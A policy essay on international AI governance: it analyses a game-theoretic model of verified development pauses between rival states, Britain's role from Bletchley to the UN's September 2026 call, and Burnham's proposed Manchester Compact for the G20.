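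Two changes extend this date. If the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause falls by about a third. Gan applies the same reduction to the risk in the game, which makes pausing more valuable and cheating less tempting, and cooperation then holds until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The agreement does not break down at that point, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. Doubling the cost of monitoring instead makes any agreement impossible.

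Even when cooperation is possible, both governments will still race if each expects the other to cheat. The minimum level of monitoring also leaves a government that cheats with a 68 per cent chance of success. That level deters a government that weighs average gains and losses, but a rival that could not accept being overtaken would want much more inspection.

### How much of the result is assumed

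Gan chose the four values, the cost of monitoring, and the 12 months the follower has to respond if the leader cheats. The AI Futures Project used its own judgment to set the six-month gap, the 12-month catch-up time, and the 75 per cent risk assumed for a single country developing at full speed. The model explains why the time to respond shrinks, but the date when cooperation fails depends on these inputs.

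| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would gain 55 per cent of control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Cooperation also depends on the level of danger. The game assumes a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40 per cent if both race. With the model's simulated risks of 2.3 and 80 per cent instead, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that a government that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than restart development. The rival knows this, so the threat of restarting does not deter it. If full-speed development in the leading country carries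 a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, cooperation is worth less and ends almost as soon as it begins.

The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, however, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader but still finishes second, because the leader's research is much faster once it restarts. If finishing first is what matters, the follower's secret work is less of a threat than it appears from the dates.

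*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments that wait to negotiate may lose the means to restrain AI before they decide to use them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, most of which are now in relatively few large data centres, where inspectors could find them. Once a dangerous model exists, a small cluster of chips can run it, and no country can prove that it has deleted every copy. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Barnett therefore recommends preparing now, for instance by tracking chips, which costs little compared with a halt.

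A government may also hesitate because it fears giving up growth for good. Finke looked at weapons and environmental treaties and found that none sets conditions for ending its limits altogether. For AI, Finke suggests a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide when development could safely go further. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. An open withdrawal is less dangerous than a secret one because the other side can restart development at once.

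### The case for showing restraint

A country might also gain from restraint without a treaty. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. This kind of restraint differs from slowing down, because the United States could continue developing powerful AI.

The United States would benefit directly from reassuring its rivals. A government that expected American AI to destroy it might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war, or take greater risks with its own AI to keep up. Modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war, because rivals are already unsure whether AI can bring that kind of dominance and whether the United States would achieve it. Patell and Guest suggest making public promises and writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how American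 models should behave. More speculatively, the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word.

Patell and Guest raise the main objections themselves. Penalties that look severe today might mean little to a country that had become overwhelmingly powerful. A sincere president could also have an aggressive successor, or change once dominance was within reach. Making a large sacrifice in advance proves little, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from lulling its rivals and would make the same sacrifice. Rivals would also have to be sure that there was no secret system elsewhere. Patell and Guest conclude that no single measure would be enough, but that several together might work if rivals were uncertain to begin with.

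American policy has mostly taken the opposite approach. Under the president's order of June 2026, a company whose model refused to help violate another country's sovereignty could lose its government contracts. This reflects a preference for keeping every military option open. It is poor evidence that the government puts growth first, because this kind of restraint would cost the American economy very little.

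### What Britain can add without a frontier lead

Britain has little frontier development to pause, but it could make an agreement between other countries cheaper to monitor. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation by almost 13 months, about twice as much as matching safety research does. A country that invented reliable, inexpensive ways to verify a pause might therefore contribute more than it could by restraining its own companies.

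AISI has some of the expertise needed to verify a pause. But it tests models that companies choose to hand over, whereas inspectors would have to find training that a government wanted to hide, by counting chips and auditing data centres. China might also refuse to accept British inspectors because the UK is a close US ally.

Britain's position as a broker has the same weakness. Burnham argues that the country can bring others together because it is close to Washington, is improving its relations with Europe and talks to China, India and Brazil. These contacts are useful, but Britain is not a neutral mediator because it depends on American models and chips. On the day he offered to be an "honest broker", Burnham also announced a partnership between British and American defence officials to deploy military AI faster, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence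 partnership with US*.

Britain has been good at bringing competing AI companies together to sign principles. Persuading them to accept a limit that costs them money is much harder, and British summits have not tried. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten principles for "responsible development" of AI, after King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit group concerned with British-American relations, drafted the text, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

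### From Bletchley to Paris

The first of those summits took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its declaration, signed by 28 countries and the European Union, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and mentioned both misuse and problems of control. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak stressed that every country present had signed, including the United States and China. Critics had told him not to invite China or said he would never reach an agreement with it.

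The declaration did not oblige anyone to limit or test a model. Quartz reported that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, wanted faster action on "the full spectrum" of risks, including those already affecting people. Both governments announced safety institutes around the time of the summit, which are better evidence of their intent than their signatures on the declaration.

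Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, and France held the third in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The statement was mainly about sharing access to AI, protecting jobs and limiting AI's energy use. It praised the earlier summits' work on safety but did not repeat the Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm. Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wanted governments to treat the risks more urgently.

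Vice-President J.D. Vance's speech is the best guide to the American reasons. He told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He said excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies and warned against working with authoritarian regimes on AI.

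The British government gave almost the opposite explanation. A spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, and a government source denied that ministers were trying to please Washington. But a Labour MP told the Guardian that Britain had little choice but to follow the United States. Three days after the summit, ministers renamed AISI and emphasised security, which is consistent with both the official explanation and a wish to sound more like the new US administration.

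The refusal to sign in Paris is weak evidence of how either government weighs safety. Signing would not have delayed any model or cost a company anything, and a minister who cared mainly about catastrophe could reasonably have found the text too weak. Vance's speech is stronger evidence about the United States, because he openly ranked opportunity above safety and the administration had already cancelled Biden's reporting requirements. Britain's repeated postponement of its own AI bill is much more informative than its refusal to sign.

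### The United Nations in September 2026

By the time world leaders met in New York in September 2026, AI agents had broken into outside systems and the heads of the leading laboratories had asked for a slowdown. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first signatories were 22 leaders from the European Union and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa.

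The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI reaches certain capability levels.

The world leaders' call for global oversight of frontier AI is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text sets no thresholds and establishes no agency. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that the text does not directly propose slowing AI down. Most of the signatories also have little frontier industry of their own, so they could ask for strict testing knowing that foreign companies would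 bear most of the cost. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

The next day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" and would encourage AI, "not rein it in". The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reports that he again dismissed the concerns about AI as a "hoax".

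Trump's refusal even to consider an international scheme is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear of China prevents the United States from slowing down. A government with that fear should welcome limits that could be shown to bind China too, but Trump named no conditions that would change his mind. His objection may have been partly to the United Nations. Stubb seems to have expected that objection, and told Politico that the new institution need not be part of the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

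The administration was also willing to talk to China directly. On 20 September, four days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, senior officials from the two countries met and promised further discussions on AI safety. Talks between the two leading powers are closer to what Gan's model requires than a statement by 20 countries that do not lead in frontier AI. But a promise of further talks requires neither side to give anything up, so it is only a small exception to Trump's general position.

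Burnham spoke a few hours after Trump. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Burnham said people should heed the warnings of an existential risk and elected governments must make the fundamental decisions. He offered to broker "a single set of global principles and standards" through Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. British officials had also told AI companies that they expected full visibility of new models and might legislate to get it. In *PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham (2026) also described AI as a danger when used by an enemy, because it will multiply the effect of Russian disinformation.

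Critics asked why Britain had not signed the Norwegian and Finnish call. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, called the signatories Britain's "natural allies". He thought the government wanted to stay aligned with the United States partly because of AISI's special access to American models, but he saw no reason for that to stop it from signing. He believed Britain could have signed and then offered to negotiate with Washington about how to put the call into practice.

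ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests, more generously, that countries such as Britain and France may prefer to lead an initiative of their own. France had arranged a Security Council meeting on AI for the same week, and Burnham had the G20 as a forum. He also welcomed the call and promised to bring it into the G20 work.

Even so, the evidence that Britain was deferring to Washington is stronger here than for Paris, because some of it comes from the prime minister himself. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports that, before his first meeting with Trump, Burnham said he wanted a "sweet spot" between doom-mongering and having no further guardrails, and that he would want to "assure President Trump" of this. He is unlikely to have objected to most of what the call asked for, since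 he asked for much the same two months later. The demand for mandatory testing may have been awkward, because Britain had promised to make testing compulsory and had not yet done so.

Signing might have damaged the American goodwill that Britain depends on for models, chips, trade and defence, although it would not have directly reduced investment in Britain. Economic interest may therefore have influenced the decision indirectly, but so may the wish to keep Trump in the negotiations, and the public record is not enough to separate the two motives.

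### What the Manchester Compact would bind anyone to do

Burnham's plan is the Manchester Compact, which he wants leaders to agree to at the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. Its first three principles are that humans must stay in control of AI, developers must disclose risks and report incidents, and independent experts must check how companies manage those risks. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes the fourth as making sure that AI benefits the public, while WSOC-TV describes it as keeping the technology away from "bad actors".

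So far, the Compact is not binding. It has no agreed text, and G20 declarations have no legal force even when every leader supports them. Its principles do not limit the speed of development or the computing power companies may use, and they do not provide for the chip declarations, inspections and planned responses that a verified pause would need. AISI was expected to propose technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. These could make the principles more precise, but developers would have to follow the standards only if national governments made them law.

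Britain is in a weak position to ask for an international agreement. Burnham wants one before he introduces an AI law, but it would depend on such laws to have any effect. A British act on testing and incident reports would give other countries a working example and show that Britain was prepared to accept some cost itself.

The G20 decides by consensus, which gives Washington and Beijing a further advantage, since either could dilute the text until it required no sacrifice from them. A Politico report, summarised by the Greek news site Enikos on 4 December, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Støre had been more encouraging in September, when he told Politico that he would be glad to see the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency take up the subject because these groups are more focused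 than the UN.

WSOC-TV reports that controlling AI will be the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency. Burnham gives up a little by choosing this goal, since he could have used the presidency to seek trade or investment. Anyone will be able to see by November 2027 whether he succeeded, but that timetable is slow for a danger that AISI's directors think may arrive soon.

If Trump refuses to join, Burnham could try to form what Enikos calls a "coalition of the willing". The group could require testing before a model went on sale in any member country, though it could not stop development in California or Shanghai. An American company might give up British customers to avoid a test, but it would find it much harder to give up customers in Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain as well. All four countries have already signed the call that Britain declined to join.
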